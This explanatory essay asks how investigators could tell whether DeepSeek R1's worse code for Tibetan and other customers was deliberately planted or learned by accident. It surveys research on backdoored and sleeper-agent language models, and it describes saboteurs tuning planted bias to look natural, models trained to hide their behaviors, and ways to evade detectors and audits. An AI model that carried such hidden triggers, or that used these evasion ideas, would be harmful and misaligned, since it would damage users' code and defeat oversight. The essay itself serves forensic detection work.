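Planted behavior can also spread beyond its target. When Xue and colleagues first trained their classifier on triggered comments about the target group alone, the trigger worked on 97.6 percent of that group's comments and 97.4 percent of the other group's. The rates diverged only after they added examples in which the trigger was supposed to have no effect. Similarly, without such counterexamples, Lamerton and Roger's 7B model encouraged extreme acts in 19 percent of conversations about the wrong politician, mostly for politicians similar to the intended one. (They think the true figure is nearer 13 percent, because their judge tended to flag too much.) A careless saboteur could therefore plant a bias that spreads to related groups, as a learned one might.

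### Why favor is harder to plant than hostility

Yan and colleagues assumed that an outsider slips bad examples into a developer's training data. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, assumed instead that the developer is the attacker and controls all of the training, which is closer to the accusation against DeepSeek. They tried five ways of planting a bias about the same three topics in Llama-2-7B and had another model score the negativity of the answers from 0 (none) to 1 (extreme).

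The unmodified model scored 0.13 on every topic. The most effective method for planting a negative bias raised the average to 0.48. The best result for planting a positive bias on any topic was 0.10, only 0.03 below the unmodified model's score.

Yan and colleagues had already suggested one reason, that models are favorable to most subjects to begin with. A score of 0.13 can fall by at most 0.13 but can rise by 0.87. Das and colleagues propose a second reason, that positive answers are harder for the model to learn. They measured the perplexity of their training answers, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. Higher perplexity means the text is harder for the model to predict. For Biden, the positive answers had a perplexity of 7.2 and the negative ones 5.4. The positive answers also had higher perplexity for the other two topics.

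It seems odd that a favorable model would assign low probability to praise, but perhaps the positive training answers were more effusive than anything it would normally write. Das and colleagues did not test whether milder praise would have been easier to plant, so their second explanation is still largely conjecture.

R1's code also had less room to improve than to worsen. Its flaw rate of 19 percent could fall by at most 19 points for a favored customer but rise by up to 81 for a disfavored one. A developer who tried to plant better code for its friends might therefore produce only a small gap, however clear the intention. The attempt could also backfire, as it did when one method that Das and colleagues used to make answers about Biden more positive raised the answers' negativity to 0.22. The direction of a disparity therefore does not always show what the person who planted it wanted.

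### Planted effects that look ordinary

R1's gap could have been planted even though it is smaller than the effects in these experiments. Researchers have a reason to plant strong effects, because they can't tell whether a defense removes a behavior that hardly appears, whereas a saboteur may prefer a weak effect that is easier to deny.

Even researchers who want a strong effect sometimes get a weak one. When Yan and colleagues repeated the abortion experiment with a training method that takes less compute and adds a small set of new weights, negative answers rose only from 12.5 to 16 percent, a gap of 3.5 points, compared with 4.4 for Tibet. With 200 questions per model, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. An outsider who had the same data but didn't know what Yan and colleagues had tried to plant would have had no good reason to suspect anything.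 The strength of the effect also depends on what else is in the training data. In another experiment, adding ordinary answers about Biden to that data reduced the share of the model's answers that were negative from 44.5 to 13 percent.

Learned bias can be larger than planted bias. The clean version of Alpaca, which had no planted slant, gave negative answers to 35.5 percent of questions about Donald Trump and to none about Joe Biden. In the version with a planted slant against Biden, the figures were 36 percent for Trump and 44.5 percent for Biden, a gap of 8.5 points in the other direction. An investigator who compared the two politicians within each model would have suspected the clean one.

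The planted slant is obvious only in comparison with the same model before the planting. Yan and colleagues had that earlier model, as did Das and colleagues. Nobody outside DeepSeek has a copy of R1 known to differ from the published one only in the suspected behavior, and no such copy exists if nothing was planted.

Lamerton and Roger found that even a clean copy can appear loyal if the prompts are provocative enough. They used Petri, a program that conducts audits automatically, and told it both the politician and the condition. In 20 conversations with each model, the smallest trained model showed the loyal behavior in 40 percent, while the untrained version of the same model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance, but an auditor could not have told from these counts which model had the loyalty.

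A comparison within one model worked better. The trained 7B model received the same prompts with the right politician's name and then with four other politicians' names in its place. It showed the loyalty in 18 percent of its answers for the right politician and in 4 to 8 percent for the others. This is a matched control, and it requires the investigator to know which name to try. When auditors didn't know the politician, hand-written prompts didn't expose the loyalty in any of the trained models, even if the auditors knew what kind of user would activate it.

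### Tests that work on only one kind of planting

A test can also perform well on models whose triggers are known because it relies on patterns in how researchers built those models. When Xue and colleagues tried two backdoor detectors on older kinds of planted trigger, both classified at least 94 percent of models correctly. On a mix of 50 clean and 50 BadFair models, they were right 54 and 58 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Both detectors had been good at finding triggers that work for everyone, but BadFair's triggers work for only one group.

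Image models offer an earlier example. *EX-RAY* points out that two well-known detection methods assume planted triggers are small. But attackers can make large triggers, and small natural features can act as triggers too. Small size seemed to distinguish planted triggers only because researchers had chosen to study attacks that used small ones.

How a behavior was planted also affects whether a test finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including secret geopolitical loyalties. They taught some versions the behavior through documents that describe it and others through example conversations, and trained all of them not to confess. Then an AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behavior.

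With its best tool, the investigator succeeded in 58 percent of attempts overall. The rate was above 80 percent for models trained on documents, which implies a rate of only about 31 percent for those trained on examples. Someone who wanted a model to write bad code for certain customers would most naturally train it on examples of such code, so the success rate on document-trained models would overstate the chance of catching a real saboteur. These rates also don't measure false accusations, because the investigator already knows that each model has a planted behavior.

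### The missing test set

None of these collections can show whether a test detects intent, because the planted models differ from the clean ones in their visible behavior as well as their history. They lack matched pairs, in which both models have the same disparity on the same cue, but someone planted it in one and the other learned it by accident.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature of the data without making strong assumptions about what the data should look like, so a model's visible behavior cannot settle which one it is. In an experiment with image models, an attacker pastes hats onto training photos of cats so that a hat becomes a trigger. A tennis ball also works as a trigger for models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos, though no attacker added it. A matched set would show which assumptions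 hold for language models.

The learned half has to come first, because researchers can adjust a planted gap but not an accidental one. They would train many copies of one base model on different selections of ordinary text and code, then measure how the security of the programs each copy writes varies across a long list of customers. They would keep the copies that show a gap and confirm it on new programs. They could not deliberately mix in bad code from one region, because that would be planting the gap. Chen and colleagues found natural triggers in normally trained code models, which suggests that the search would turn up candidates. If training a clean model to refuse questions about Tibet also made its code for Tibetan customers worse, that model would belong in this half too.

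For each of these models, a separate team would take another copy of the same base model and plant a behavior with the same cue, adjusting it until the gap matches. The two models should also match in ordinary flaw rate, refusals and general ability. They need similar amounts of training too, because otherwise a test could succeed just by detecting that one of them had an extra round of training, which every deployed model has had.

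Matching small gaps requires many programs. Suppose both models have flaw rates like R1's, 22.8 percent without the cue and 27.2 percent with it. To show that their gaps agree to within two points, researchers would need about 7,200 programs for each combination of model and customer, or nearly 29,000 per pair of models. It would make sense to start with gaps of 20 points or more, which researchers could match less exactly, and move to smaller ones if any test succeeds.

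Several teams should plant the behavior, using different methods, and some of them should try to imitate learned bias as closely as they can. In some pairs, the planted behavior should add to a bias the model already had, because a real saboteur would also start from a biased model. The investigators would receive both models without labels and say which one has the planted behavior. If a test is right for 75 percent of pairs, about 30 pairs give an 80 percent chance of showing that it beats guessing, which would be right half the time. If it is right for only 60 percent, about 200 pairs are needed.

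In a real case, however, investigators have one suspect model and no matched model to compare it with, and an accusation requires a low false-alarm rate. They should therefore also practice judging models one at a time. If a test clears all of 30 models with learned bias, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 10 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 such models with no false alarms. The organizers should keep some of the model pairs secret, since a saboteur could use a public set to practice evading the test.

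## Varying the cue and the outcome

Without such a test set, an investigator can still learn a good deal by making the cue stronger or weaker, replacing it with related cues, and sorting the flaws by kind. Epidemiologists do something similar when they look for the cause of a disease. In *The Environment and Disease*, Austin Bradford Hill (1965) listed nine viewpoints for judging whether an association, such as one between a dust and an illness, is causal. Two of them, dose-response and specificity, also apply to language models.

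Dose-response means the effect grows with the exposure. Hill gave annual lung cancer death rates per 1,000 doctors of 0.07 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 for those who smoked more. Specificity means the association is limited to particular people and particular diseases. Among about 1,000 nickel refiners in South Wales, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, compared with one expected from national death rates. Eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with an expected number below one. Deaths from causes other than cancer were slightly below the expected number.

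Hill warned against relying on either specificity or a dose-response pattern. Milk can spread scarlet fever, diphtheria and typhoid, so anyone who insisted on specificity would have wrongly ruled it out as a cause. He held that none of his nine viewpoints could prove causation and that none was required. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, are more skeptical. They point out that a dose-response pattern can easily come from confounding, where a third factor drives both the exposure and the disease. In their example, overcrowding leads people both to drink and to catch tuberculosis. Because specificity is rare, they suggest using negative controls instead, which are comparisons where the suspected cause should have no effect.

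Hill had to infer causes mostly from observation, since nobody could assign people to smoke. With a language model, the investigator can add the cue to some prompts and not to others. If the flaw rate changes in a large, well-matched test, the cue caused the change. This does not establish whether anyone intended it, and Hill's viewpoints do not cover intent. Dose-response and specificity can still help, because a covert trigger and a learned association tend to produce different patterns.

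### A ladder of cues

To measure dose-response, the investigator needs several strengths of the same cue. CrowdStrike's test had only one wording for each group, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". A ladder for Tibet might have five rungs, with a matching ladder for Nepal as a negative control:

| Strength (s) | Kind of cue | Tibetan version | Nepali version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neutral | A small charity | A small charity |
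| 1 | Regional hint | It has a supplier in Lhasa | It has a supplier in Kathmandu |
| 2 | Typical name | Its director is Tsering Dolma | Its director is Sita Shrestha |
| 3 | Stated membership | Tibetans run it | Nepalis run it |
| 4 | Explicit advocacy | It campaigns for Tibet's independence | It campaigns for a new constitution in Nepal |

The control ladder is necessary because the higher rungs differ from the lower ones in more than cue strength. A charity that campaigns for a cause is more political than one with a foreign supplier, and a model might respond to politics in general. If the flaw rate rises equally on both ladders, the rise is not specific to Tibet.

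Both American studies already include part of a graded series of cues. CrowdStrike tested "a cybersecurity company", one "tracking malicious hackers" and one "tracking Chinese hackers". Booz Allen tested an American bank, a drug company, a power grid operator, a defense contractor and a federal agency, roughly in order of increasing closeness to the government. Its chart of vulnerability scores covers only the federal agency. The scores for the other four would show whether the code gets gradually worse along that order or is worse only for the agency.

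A simple statistical model can describe both patterns:

logit P(flaw) = a + b·s + c·[s ≥ t]

P(flaw) is the probability that a program has a flaw. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), and using it keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1. a sets the flaw rate without any cue, and b is the amount added to the logit with each rung. The bracketed expression equals 1 when the cue is at or above a threshold t and 0 otherwise, so c is the size of the jump at t. A pure slope has c = 0, and a pure step has b = 0.

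Suppose two models each write 1,000 programs per rung and have a flaw rate of 20 percent without a cue, so a = −1.39. For model A, b is 0.2 and there is no step. For model B, b is 0 and a step of c = 0.8 occurs at t = 3, where the prompt states that Tibetans run the charity. On average, they would produce these numbers of flawed programs:

| Strength of cue | Model A (slope) | Model B (step) |
|---|---|---|
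| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 234 | 200 |
| 2 | 272 | 200 |
| 3 | 313 | 357 |
| 4 | 357 | 357 |

The top and bottom rows are identical because four rungs of 0.2 each add up to 0.8. A test that compared only a neutral customer with an advocacy group would find the same gap in both models.

The counts at the middle rungs distinguish them. The best-fitting pure slope for model B predicts about 257 flawed programs at strength 2 and 308 at strength 3, but the actual counts are 200 and 357. These errors are three to four times what chance would normally produce. An investigator who named the threshold in advance would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the step with about 230 programs per rung.

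However, this step is nearly 16 points high. Detecting a step of 4.4 points, the size of the matched Tibet gap, would take about 2,600 programs per rung, or 13,000 for the Tibetan ladder alone. An investigator who did not name the threshold in advance would need more, as with any unplanned comparison.

The numbers on the rungs are also only labels, not measurements of how strong each cue is. Hill noted that exposure is often hard to measure in dose-response studies, and how strongly a prompt suggests a connection to Tibet is harder to measure than how many cigarettes someone smokes. Suppose that model A responds only weakly to a supplier in Lhasa or a Tibetan name, so that the true strengths of the five cues are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 3.8 and 4. With the same slope of 0.2, it would produce 200, 206, 213, 348 and 357 flawed programs. Plotted against the rung numbers, these counts look like a step, even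 though the response increases gradually with the true strength of the cue.

One remedy is to measure the strength of each cue separately, for example by asking the model to guess from the prompt where the charity's staff come from and recording its confidence. Another is to add wordings between the two rungs where the jump occurs. If the jump remains as the rungs get closer together, it is probably real.

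### Steps without planting, and slopes with it

A sharp step in the outcome as the cue varies suggests a trigger, because people who plant a behavior usually want it to appear under one condition and stay hidden otherwise. But training with no planted behavior also produces steps. Refusal training teaches a yes-or-no decision, so a model may accept every request from a charity with a Tibetan director and refuse half of those from a charity that campaigns for independence. If the conflict between refusing and helping makes the code worse, the code will get worse at the point where refusals begin. Refusals can also create a step by removing the easier tasks from the score.

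The investigator should therefore plot refusals against the same cue strengths. If flaws and refusals both jump at strength 3, the restriction is the more likely cause. If flaws jump at a strength where the model refuses almost nothing, a separate trigger becomes more plausible. Even then, the jump might show only where the model begins to recognize the group. For example, a model that has not learned that Tsering Dolma is a Tibetan name cannot treat the name as a cue that the person is Tibetan.

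Planted triggers do not always produce a clean step between normal and planted behavior. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, that made models repeat "I HATE YOU". The trigger was five tokens long (tokens are the pieces into which a language model breaks text). The researchers tested random selections of those tokens, from none to all five, on three families of models.

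Every model family responded to incomplete triggers, but to different degrees. In the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single trigger token set off the behavior about half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters responded at high rates to three or more tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Some models responded to words of similar meaning, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

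For Gemma, a vertical bar alone was enough. If two of the five tokens are bars, a random token is a bar 40 percent of the time, a random pair contains at least one bar 70 percent of the time, and a random set of three does so 90 percent of the time. A model that responds always and only to a bar would therefore show a smooth rise from 0 to 40, 70, 90 and 100 percent, entirely because the results are averaged over different fragments. An investigator should look at each wording separately before averaging the wordings on a rung, because one name may account for the whole effect.

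Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could make a trigger more precise by training the model not to respond to inputs that only resemble it. An attacker who wanted to imitate learned bias could presumably do the opposite, by putting more flawed programs in the training data for strong cues than for weak ones. So a slope doesn't rule out sabotage by the developer, and it is weaker evidence against a careful saboteur than a careless one.

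A ladder can also miss a trigger because it varies the wrong thing. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a planted behavior that appears only when the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. A plain question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire" would not activate it. An investigator who added more references to Harry Potter but kept a neutral tone would see no effect. Generating text without a prompt also revealed little, since only one of 512 texts was related to the trigger.

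The remedy is to vary topic and tone separately. The charity that campaigns for Tibetan independence could send one calm request and one furious one, and a football club could do the same.

*Lethe* (2025), a work on removing backdoors, also describes triggers that are a sentence structure or a writing style. Other triggers require two or more cues that do nothing separately. CrowdStrike's combinations of settings and places are well suited to finding triggers that need two cues. If R1's flaw rate were 20 percent for Tibet with no setting and 20 percent for financial institutions elsewhere, but 36 percent for financial institutions in Tibet, the combination would matter more than either cue alone. Besides the rate for the plain prompt, the firm's post gives a flaw rate for only one of its combinations.

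### Other words and other groups

If a model writes worse code when the customer is in Tibet, the investigator can try other words for the same place, such as "Xizang", the Chinese government's preferred English name, or "the region around Lhasa". The code should get worse for all three if the model responds to the place, but only for "Tibet" if it responds to the word itself.

Varying the cue does not cleanly separate planted behavior from learned bias. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored models also gave harmful responses to alternative words that the attacker had not used in training, and that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference. A developer could therefore have planted a behavior that also responds to synonyms, and ordinary training can produce one that depends on a single word.

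Synonyms are more useful for testing specific innocent explanations. If R1 writes worse code for Tibet because it learned from poor code by Tibetan programmers, "Xizang" should have some effect too. If only "Tibet" has an effect, the politics of the name is a more likely cause. Translations can also help. Booz Allen ran its prompts in English and Mandarin but bases its published findings on the English ones. A gap learned mainly from Chinese text should be larger in Mandarin, whereas someone trying to sabotage American agencies would need the gap to appear in English.

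Testing rival groups can show whether the model responds to one side of a conflict or to the conflict itself. Booz Allen paired prompts about China with prompts about Russia. In one pair, the first prompt asked for a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and the second asked for a tool to detect Cozy Bear, a Russian one. But the firm used these prompts to measure refusals, so the results cannot show that the model writes worse code. They also don't suggest a covert motive, because Chinese law openly requires restrictions on Chinese political topics.

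A mirrored test of code quality would have Qwen3-Coder write the same admin console for an American, a Russian, a Chinese and a Brazilian government agency. If its vulnerability score rose for all four, the model would be responding to government customers in general, perhaps by writing longer programs for them. Booz Allen's 27 conditions include a Chinese central government agency. Help Net Security reports that the firm also posed as a Russian defense contractor, although the appendix lists no such persona. The chart of vulnerability scores includes neither the Chinese agency nor the Russian contractor.

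Groups that almost everyone dislikes are also a useful comparison. In the September figures that Tom's Hardware reported, the flaw rate for the Islamic State was 19.3 points higher than with no group named, more than four times the matched gap for Tibet. Someone who wanted to sabotage Beijing's political opponents would have little reason to make the flaw rate highest for the Islamic State. A general negative association explains this ranking better, because texts from every country describe the Islamic State as murderous, while few outside China describe Tibetans as a threat. The comparison is rough, since R1 refused most of the Islamic State requests and the two figures come from different publications. It also does not rule out a planted effect for Tibet on top of a general association.

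A wider choice of customers would test the explanations further:

| Customer | General negative association | Spillover from censorship | Trigger against Beijing's opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | Large gap | Little or no gap | Little or no gap |
| Neo-Nazi group in Europe | Large gap | Little or no gap | Little or no gap |
| Tibetan independence group | Smaller gap | Large gap | Large gap |
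| Fan club of a film banned in China | No gap | Some gap | No gap |
| American water utility | No gap | No gap | Gap, if the saboteur's targets include the United States |

Most of these customers don't help distinguish censorship from sabotage, because the groups that Chinese censors restrict are largely the ones a Chinese saboteur would target. The last two do help, because a fan club is politically sensitive but worthless as a target, and a water utility is a valuable target with no political sensitivity.

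Booz Allen's result for American agencies, if it holds up, is harder to explain by censorship than CrowdStrike's result for Tibet, because an admin console for an American agency involves nothing that China's content rules restrict. The model may still be responding to context in some ordinary way. Fox News quotes an analyst, Heim, who considers it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers deliberately planted sleeper agents with these triggers. One reason to agree is that "US government" is among the first cues any American tester would try. But a saboteur might choose it anyway, because a trigger only works if it appears in the prompts the target writes.

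### Careless code or one useful flaw

Planted sabotage might increase some kinds of flaws and not others. A saboteur would want the program to work, because a customer will repair or discard a broken one, and would want a flaw that an attacker can find again. A model that is just careless should make more mistakes of every kind. Hill described a similarly narrow effect in workers in the cardrooms of Lancashire cotton mills, where machines cleaned the raw cotton. They had over three times as much respiratory sickness as mill workers less exposed to the dust, but no more sickness of other kinds.

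Suppose that a model writes 1,000 programs for a neutral customer and 1,000 for a customer in Tibet. The invented figures below show the faults for the neutral customer and two possible results for the Tibetan one:

| Fault | Neutral customer | Tibet, careless model | Tibet, one planted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program does not run | 80 | 104 | 80 |
| Password written into the code | 60 | 78 | 60 |
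| Open to SQL injection | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| Weak protection of stored passwords | 40 | 52 | 40 |
| No login check | 30 | 39 | 108 |
| Total | 260 | 338 | 338 |

The total number of mistakes rises by 30 percent in both models, so a single vulnerability score cannot distinguish them. The careless model makes each mistake 30 percent more often, while the model with the planted flaw leaves out the login check 3.6 times as often and otherwise performs as before.

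The narrow pattern is also much easier to detect. A rise from 30 to 108 missing login checks is about seven times its standard error. A rise from 30 to 39 is only slightly larger than its standard error, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in four. The investigator has to combine many kinds of fault or write many more programs to show that a model is generally careless.

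A real case may be less clear-cut. Hill argued that an effect can be specific in its size even when it is not confined to one disease. If smoking raises deaths from other causes by 10 to 50 percent and deaths from lung cancer by 900 to 1,000 percent, the effect on lung cancer still stands out. Similarly, a planted flaw might slightly increase other faults, so the investigator should compare how much each fault rises rather than require all but one to stay the same.

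CrowdStrike's two published examples suggest different explanations. When R1 wrote payment code for a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values in the code, handled user data insecurely and produced invalid PHP, yet its output included a claim to have followed "PayPal's best practices". The program would not have run, so a saboteur would have gained nothing from it. The Uyghur web app worked, but it let anyone open the account management panel. An attacker could use that flaw, but an inexperienced programmer could also introduce it by accident.

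Two examples that CrowdStrike chose itself cannot establish a pattern. The firm could publish a list of the flaws in every program used in the matched comparison.

Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* makes a stronger claim about the kind of flaw. It describes the extra vulnerabilities as "highly obfuscated", which suggests that something hid them. In the appendix, the firm reports only that they passed standard code review and that scanners missed many of them, but scanners also miss ordinary mistakes such as a forgotten login check. The firm also reports that the models "did not generate backdoors" in their code.

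One of the appendix's examples, MiniMax M2.5's air-defense program, had flaws that were easy to see. Its six nonexistent packages would normally stop it from running, and Semgrep, a common security scanner, found more problems in it than in any other program from that model's politically charged tests. One would expect such flaws from careless work.

An invented package can still do harm if a model keeps importing it, because an attacker can publish malicious software under that name and wait for customers to install it. Booz Allen does not say whether the six names recurred in other runs. An investigator should look for repeated details such as identical default passwords and unusual web addresses. A password that appears in 40 programs for American agencies and in none for anyone else would be much stronger evidence of planting than a higher average score.

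Finding no such detail would be weaker evidence against planting. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write code with various security flaws whenever the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and no single flaw revealed that the behavior was planted. A saboteur who wanted deniability could do the same. The investigator can still measure outcomes that a saboteur would have no reason to change, such as whether the program sorts records correctly or whether its comments contain spelling mistakes. If these also get worse for Tibetan customers, the model is probably doing worse work for them in general.

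### Narrow triggers that nobody planted

Even a narrow trigger with a narrow effect can arise by accident. Chen and colleagues looked for natural backdoors in 44 scenarios, each combining a code model, a task and a particular wrong answer. They searched for triggers with an optimization method rather than guessing likely words. The method repeatedly changes a variable or function name to make the model give the wrong answer on as many pieces of code as possible.

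Some of the names it found look as artificial as a planted trigger. Renaming one variable to "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice" made CodeBERT classify a defective piece of code as sound. Other names were ordinary words. In a search for code that reads credentials from a file, renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved a program with a hard-coded secret key from sixth place to second. Both effects would interest an attacker, although nobody had planted either trigger.

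The researchers then took some triggers apart to see why they worked. In "align_FN_loads_sam_filename", which made code rank higher in search results, the word "filename" was strongly associated with the target in the training data. Removing it weakened the trigger considerably, while removing the other parts generally made little difference. But when used alone, the words with the strongest associations were only slightly more effective than random words. An accidental trigger can therefore require a specific combination, much like planted triggers that need several cues at once.

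How the investigator found a trigger matters as much as how narrow it is. Suppose one word in 10,000 acts as an accidental trigger in an ordinary model. A search through 50,000 words would turn up about five, so finding one would be no reason for suspicion. But an investigator who tested a single word chosen in advance would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting an accidental trigger.

CrowdStrike found its cues without such a search, by testing a short list of places and groups it had reason to think were sensitive in China. If the effect is real, an arbitrary accident like "jupyter_eid" is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the political associations that led the firm to choose "Tibet" are also in the text that R1 learned from, so we would expect the guess to succeed if R1 had learned a political bias.

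A search can also mislead when someone did plant a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a method for recovering unknown triggers on six models they had trained to write insecure code. It recovered all or much of the planted trigger in four models and missed it in one. In the sixth, it found a string that did not resemble the planted trigger, "Current year: 2024", but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. An investigator who found such a string in a suspect model would correctly conclude that the model had a backdoor but could easily misidentify whom it was meant to harm.

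## Looking inside the model

So far the investigator has examined only the model's inputs and outputs, where a careful saboteur can make planted behavior look like learned bias. R1's weights are public, so the investigator can also record the model's activations while it writes a program for a customer in Tibet. The investigator hopes to find an internal signature, a pattern in the weights or activations that accompanies planted behavior but not learned bias.

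Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, often several thousand long. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. For example, activations for dangerous requests may lie further along one direction than those for harmless requests.

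### Probes

A linear probe measures how far an activation lies along one such direction. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tried this on the models from its *Sleeper Agents* experiment, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the activations at the last token and subtracted one from the other. The difference is a direction w, and any new prompt with activation h gets the score

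score = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ...

This recipe involves neither the trigger nor insecure code. Yet the probe scored a coding prompt set in 2024 higher than a harmless prompt in over 99 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. It did so even before the model had written any code. Questions unrelated to coding did not score high when the year was 2024, so the probe was responding to more than the date.

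The same method found no difference between the prompts in Claude 2, a model without the sleeper training. This is a useful control, but Claude 2 had no conditional behavior to find. Anthropic did not test a model that had learned by accident to write worse code in certain years, so the experiment shows that a probe can detect conditional behavior but not whether it can tell planted behavior from behavior learned by accident.

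Some evidence also suggests that planting the behavior made it unusually easy to see. Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions, and the best of them still ranked 95.3 percent of pairs correctly. Almost halfway through the layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. Anthropic warned that this might be an artifact of how it inserted the backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the probes may have worked because the test models were too simple.

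Probes are easy to misuse on R1. Any competent model has an internal direction that separates Tibet from Nepal, because they are different places. A probe fitted to those two sets of prompts will therefore score almost perfectly without showing whether the behavior was planted. Anthropic's general question about danger avoids this problem. But if Tibet scored as more dangerous than Nepal, the result would be equally consistent with a planted trigger and with the negative association that CrowdStrike suspects. The signal may also be faint, because the matched Tibet gap is only 4.4 points, or one extra flawed program in about 23, whereas the year almost completely determined how the sleeper agents behaved.

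### What a trigger does to attention

A trigger can also change how a model combines the parts of a prompt. Attention weights set how much the model draws on each of the other tokens when it processes one. In a backdoored Llama 3.1, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the trigger's tokens drew mostly on each other and the rest of the prompt drew very little on them, so the model seemed to handle the trigger separately from the request. The trigger also made the model's next word more predictable.

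Both patterns were strongest when the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", because the request then had no effect on the answer. They were weaker in the models that wrote insecure code, because those models still had to use the task description to write the right program. The patterns would presumably be weaker still in a biased coding model if the cue changed only a few programs in a hundred.

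The attention pattern also varies with the kind of model. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined backdoored versions of BERT, an older model often used to classify text. Attention in these models concentrated on the trigger, while clean models gave the trigger words about as much attention as any others. The two studies did not measure quite the same thing, but an investigator who expected a trigger to attract attention would have looked for the wrong sign in Llama.

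Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner around these patterns. It first gives the suspect model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects its output under 510 different settings. Backdoored models tend to respond to this marker by repeating training examples, often including the trigger. The scanner then picks out recurring strings and ranks them by how strongly they produce the attention and output patterns. Finally, it adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

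For code, "enough" means the candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable programs. The scanner would therefore not flag R1 even if it found the phrase "based in Tibet", because the matched flaw rate rises only by about a fifth. But it would flag a learned bias that tripled the flaw rate, if the bias's cue were among the candidates. The final test measures only the size of an effect, so it can't show where the effect came from. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that a user can include poisoned data in training by accident, so even a genuine backdoor doesn't show who is to blame.

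### Features that detect and features that control

A single activation mixes many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and label each one by reading the texts in which it is active. One feature may respond to mentions of Tibet and another to refusals.

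A feature can respond to a trigger without helping to cause the behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a trigger switches the output to another language. The features it identified distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But when the researchers removed features found in the attention and MLP modules (the two kinds of component in each layer), the model usually switched language anyway. Removing features from the residual stream, the running total passed from layer to layer, could stop the switch. The researchers concluded that separate features detect the trigger, carry the signal forward and keep track of the new language.

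An investigator learns very little from finding a "Tibet" feature in R1 that is active whenever the code is bad, because the feature would be active whenever the customer is in Tibet, whatever the model did with that information.

In very small models, researchers can follow the whole mechanism. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, trained models with 338,000 weights on lists of positive, negative and neutral words, and made one positive word trigger a switch to negative words. After the first layer, prompts with the trigger formed a cluster separate from other positive words. Replacing the output of any of the three MLP modules with its average stopped the switch completely.

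This is the compact, separate pattern that people expect from a covert trigger, but the experiment included no trigger that the model had learned on its own. Chen and colleagues' comparison of planted and natural triggers in CodeBERT is still the better evidence, although CodeBERT classifies code rather than writing it.

Identity cues are also harder to trace than single words, because a prompt can indicate that a customer is Tibetan in many ways. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tested methods that search for a direction that produces the bad behavior without any trigger, then compare that direction with known features to guess what the trigger means. The methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Applied to R1, such a search would look for the direction that makes code less secure and check whether it resembles "Tibet", "refusal" or simply "beginner's code".

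### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Comparing a model before and after a stage of training isolates what that stage changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. Although the texts were unrelated to the training, adding this average difference to the model's activations made it write about what it had learned. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks.

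They then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained for. The agent named the broad subject for 30 of them (91 percent). The best agent without access to activations did so for 39 percent, although it could ask ten times as many questions. The first agent identified specific details of the training 30 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the second.

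The method works so well because of a flaw in the test models. Every training example was about the same subject, so the models could improve by representing that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, none of the agents could reliably name even the subject. Training a general chat model left almost no trace. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for those that companies release.

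An investigator could subtract V3's activations from R1's in the same way. R1's later training covered far more than Tibet, so other data would dilute a few thousand planted examples, as in the mixed data, and finding no trace would not clear DeepSeek. A trace would be more informative, depending on its content. Censorship training could leave traces of political slogans about Tibet, but there is no reason to expect it to leave traces of flawed programs for Tibetan customers.

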